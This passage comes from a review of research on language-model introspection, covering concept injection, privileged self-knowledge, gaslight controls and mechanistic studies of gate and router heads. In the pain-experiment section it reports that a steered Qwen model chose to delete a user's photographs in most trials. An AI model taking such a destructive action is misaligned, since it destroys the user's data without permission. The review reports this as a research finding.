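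A model that always answered "low" would also be right at a temperature of 0.5, so the example works only if the answer changes with the setting. When it does, the temperature affects the text and the model infers the temperature from the text. Comșa and Shanahan consider this a minimal case of introspection. But anyone who read the text could make the same inference, so the model doesn't need to inspect anything inside itself.

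### Four criteria

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a model's report about its internal state to meet four criteria.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims to know something that it doesn't know |
| Grounding | The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would change it | A model correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because its training taught it to |
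| Internality | The state affects the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written | A model notices that it keeps mentioning the sea and concludes that it must be obsessed with it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state before it puts the state into words | A researcher stimulates the activity for "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes "love" the likeliest next word |

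A correct temperature estimate can meet the first two criteria but not internality. The last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for it. He asks a question that the stimulated concept doesn't answer by itself. For example, an impulse to say "love" can complete the sentence "I am thinking about", but it doesn't answer whether the model notices an unexpected thought.

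### Concept injection

Lindsey's main experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) just before it answers.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remaining pattern represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model, then ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
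4. Add the bread pattern to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers. In control trials, add nothing.

A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, claimed a detection, named the right concept, and claimed the detection before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excludes trials in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own mention of the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time across 50 concepts, at the layer and strength that worked best. None of the released Claude models claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 3%.

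In one of the odder failures, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had affected what it wrote without making it report an injection.

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and it didn't say yes more often. The injection might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming a detection would give it a way to do so. Lindsey therefore told the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials. Random patterns had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

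The results depend heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of the injected concept.

Another of his experiments is closer to a natural use of self-inspection. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to something unrelated, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before that reply, it tended to say it had meant the word. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have used something about its earlier internal state.

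### Privileged access

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it has information that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. Researchers can test for this without changing any activations, by comparing how well models predict themselves with how well they predict each other. Kadavath and colleagues made this comparison for models' confidence.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether its answer to a question would begin with a vowel. They trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and had it make the same predictions about the first model. The first model predicted itself better, so it seems to have used information that the records didn't contain. But it had trouble when the prediction required reasoning about a long output, such as a story,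 and the training didn't help much with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of itself.

A model might not need to inspect itself to predict its own answers better than another model can. It could partly run the computation that would produce the answer, much as someone can predict which dessert they would order by imagining the menu. Another model has different weights, so its simulation would be less accurate. The first model would then have privileged access, but it wouldn't need to represent any of its own states.

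Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for privileged access in 21 open models that had no special training in self-prediction. They measured each model's knowledge of grammar from the probabilities it gave to sentences, as BLiMP does, and also asked it about language directly. If a model's answers draw on its own knowledge, they should agree with its own probabilities better than with those of a similar model, but the researchers found no such advantage.

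The difference between the two studies may come from the training, or from what the researchers asked about. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that frontier models acquire privileged access to their own policies, meaning the tendencies that determine what they do, without being trained for it. It also finds that success doesn't transfer easily between tasks. A model may therefore have privileged access to some facts about itself and not to others.

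### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey's success rate combines detecting an injection with naming the concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured the two separately in two very large open models, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of the injections but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9% of trials. Llama detected between 4.3% and 31.7% and named the right concept in 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model had a false alarm, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

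When Qwen detected an injected concept but named the wrong one, it guessed "apple" in 74.8% of 4,733 cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant things, whatever concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it. A model with partial access to the concept should produce near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". But Lederman and Mahowald had told the grading model to be extremely lenient, so it may have counted some near misses as correct.

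Lederman and Mahowald think the model names the right concept because the injection itself makes it more likely to write that word. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, its detection rate barely changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been at the later layers. Right names also tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones. For injections at the earlier layers, however, stopping before the answer made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Some information about the concept must therefore have remained after the injection stopped, although it could have influenced the answer without the model recognising it.

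They also found that Qwen tended to answer yes to strange questions during an injection. At many layers, it reported that another model had received an injected thought as often as it reported receiving one itself, so they focused on layers where this happened less. Even there, at one setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so it seems to detect some injections, but the raw rates probably overstate how often.

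### Clues in the input

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, in which a model represents something about its own representations. Suppose a program printed "my activations were altered" whenever its internal activity passed a threshold. The report would be accurate and would depend on the program's internal state, but the program would be responding to a signal, much as a smoke alarm does, rather than examining itself.

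Singh and colleagues first re-examined studies in which models seemed to read their own internal activity. In one study, researchers had sorted sentences about everyday acts into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict which group a new sentence belonged to. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers given only the input did at least as well. When they based the groups on an arbitrary pattern of activity, unrelated to whether the act was wrong, the model did little better than always choosing the larger group would have.

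Another study asked models to judge how strongly they held a belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only a pair of names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", did at least as well, with 48% to 57% right.

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text stays the same. But a model could pass by detecting that something is odd, without detecting that anyone has altered its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore added "gaslight" trials, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported injections in these trials too. When the models could also answer that the text was responsible, Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen mostly answered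 that nothing had happened.

This is good evidence that these models can't tell where an unusual state comes from, but weaker evidence that they don't detect the state. The gaslight prompt also changes a model's activations, and a person can notice a tune in their head without knowing how it got there. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing their origin, and conclude only that passing Lindsey's test doesn't establish introspection in their strong sense. They couldn't repeat the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, because outsiders don't have access to the activations.

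### The pain experiment

A model might seem more likely to report a state that strongly affects its behavior than a stray thought about bread. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested this with a pattern that earlier researchers had extracted by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern and in 16% to 29% with a sadness pattern.

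Ferrara added the patterns while models read neutral tasks and wrote their answers. He then asked the models whether anything had changed and had them choose between pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. For comparison, he ran trials with no injection and trials with random patterns that disrupted the output equally. In a "text-only" control, the model saw its altered answer again without the injection. Reports that were equally accurate in this control could have come from reading the words, so the control directly checks whether the reports depend on the model's internal state.

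The smaller models gave 52,920 reports across 108 conditions. In 106 of those conditions, the injected state added less than 2.5 percentage points to what the text alone revealed. Qwen2.5-32B did not name the pain in any of its 2,880 trials.

The models might have failed because the injection had ended by the time Ferrara asked, so he repeated the test with the pattern active throughout the question and the report. At about the strength the earlier researchers had used, no model named pain more than 1.9% of the time. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage that it hadn't written under the injection. The stronger injection affected all its judgements about emotion, including those about itself.

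The information was still inside the models. A simple classifier could tell pain from sadness using the activations just before the report, with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% in the text-only control. Ferrara also used 80 tasks to train a small add-on for four of his model set-ups. With the add-on, these set-ups correctly named pain, sadness and fear on all 40 held-out tasks.

"Pain" may be the wrong name for the state. In a check on Llama, none of 160 completions contained a word for physical pain. Under the pain pattern, the model instead wrote about being guilty, stupid or worthless, so it might have had little reason to choose "pain" from the list. But that wouldn't explain why the models so often reported that nothing had changed. The models were also fairly small and dated from 2024, so current ones might do better.

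### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers have found some of the parts of the model that produce successful reports, so these failures don't mean that every success is a fluke. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Uzay Macar and colleagues, who found internal features that respond to an injection and suppress other "gate" features. Without that suppression, the gate features make the model answer that it detects nothing. Ferrara writes that Macar and colleagues found that the ability to detect injections emerges when developers train a model on preferences between answers.

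If "no" is the default answer, a model may register more injections than it reports. Lederman and Mahowald found signs of this in injection trials where their models answered "no". In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials with no injection, but they fell again in the last layers.

Zou and colleagues point out that Macar's team studied an approximation of the model and relied on another model to grade its answers. Zou's team avoided both by using a task with exact answers. They showed a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the altered word. Averaged over six versions of the task, Gemma was right on 66% of injected trials, Qwen on 54% and Llama on 44%. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. When nothing was injected, Qwen and Gemma correctly answered "none" almost 90% of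 the time. Llama did so 63% of the time, and only 13% in one version, so some of its apparent detections were probably guesses.

Researchers traced the model's answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. About 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it chose. In one experiment, the researchers combined gate-head activity from an injection at one position with router-head activity from an injection at another. The model named the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%.

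This is strong evidence of grounding, since changing particular internal components predictably changed the report. But Zou and colleagues tested only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, and their result doesn't settle the dispute about second-order computation. They argue that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change. Singh and colleagues could answer that a gate and a router might just work like a smoke alarm that also indicates which room the smoke is in.

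Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give another reason to be cautious when a model correctly locates a change to its activations. They strongly altered the activations for one of nine sentences in the open model OLMo 3 32B and trained a simple classifier to find that sentence from the model's later activity. Even when the model was untrained and its weights were random, the classifier was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Such a change evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model can report its location without any general ability to inspect its own processing.

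### Whether training creates the ability

Rubin and colleagues also followed the model through pretraining. After 8.4 billion tokens, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, but the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of pretraining, the model's answers were right 89.6% of the time, so it had learned to use information that was present long before its answers reflected it.

Developers can speed this up with introspection fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on reports about its internal states. Ely Hahami and colleagues used it to make small models better at finding an altered sentence. Ferrara's add-on did something similar for pain. In his case, training connected existing information to the model's answer. It clearly didn't create that information, because the classifier could already read it.

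Accuracy on new states matters more than accuracy on the trained ones, because a general ability to inspect internal states should work at least partly on states the model wasn't trained on. Ferrara trained his smaller models on some states and tested them on others. They named every trained state correctly, but Llama named none of the new ones and Qwen at most 6%. For many of the new states, the models reported that nothing was there, and they gave most of the others the names of similar states they had learned. Another team trained models to detect injections and found that the skill extended only to concepts with patterns similar to those in training. In both cases, the models seem to have learned to recognise particular signals.

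Training can also change what a model reports about its internal states without improving its knowledge of them. One of Ferrara's models had an add-on that removed its trained habit of denying feelings. With one wording of the question, it reported a pattern with no emotional character in 90% to 96% of trials, including those with no injection. Someone who saw only its answers after real injections might think that removing the denial had revealed an ability to detect its internal states.

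Geiping trains models to report facts about their own processing that researchers can check exactly. Some models send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. He asks such a model which expert a given layer ranked highest for a word such as "cat". With 256 experts, a random guess would be right about once in 256 tries. He reports that models can learn to answer questions like this and calls the ability proprioception, after the sense of where one's limbs are. The answers used for training have to come from the model's current state, because the weights change during training. Otherwise the model would be rewarded for inferring an outdated answer from the text.

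A model could correctly report which expert handled the word "cat" just by having learned which expert usually does. Geiping therefore requires the report to change when the internal state changes, even if the text stays the same. Researchers could test this by forcing the layer to use a different expert and asking again. A model that had only learned the usual pairing would give the same answer as before.

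### Whether general intelligence needs self-inspection

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in a 1977 article that people frequently misreport the causes of their choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the stockings' quality, and nobody mentioned the position.

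We don't conclude that those shoppers lacked general intelligence. A model that invents a creative process for its elephant poem may be doing something similar, so a false account of its own processing is weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people do detect that something has happened but then make up an explanation. The comparison is limited because the shoppers knew which pair they had chosen and were wrong only about why, whereas Qwen often couldn't name the thought itself.

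Models can sometimes report the causes of their choices better than the shoppers did. In an experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision, and the models could then report those weights accurately. The models might have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing the decision as they made it, but people presumably explain many of their own choices from stored beliefs too.

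Successful self-inspection isn't good evidence of general intelligence either. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models Lindsey tested and did best, but among the other models, performance wasn't strongly related to capability. Singh and colleagues note that if detecting injections showed introspection, Llama 3.1 70B would be substantially better at introspection than Claude was in Lindsey's tests. Geiping reports that training models to describe their internal states didn't affect their other capabilities.

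Self-inspection may still be connected to general intelligence, because a system working on an unfamiliar problem benefits from noticing that its reasoning has gone wrong. It could notice this by inspecting its internal states, but it could also reread its work, as Gemini did when it estimated its temperature. Researchers could test whether inspection helps by switching off Zou's gate heads while a model solves hard problems. If the model then caught fewer of its own mistakes, the mechanism behind its reports would also help it reason. If only the reports disappeared, self-inspection would probably matter little to its general ability.

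For now, a model's account of how it reached a proof can't show whether it worked the proof out or recalled it, because the model could describe a mathematician's steps in either case.
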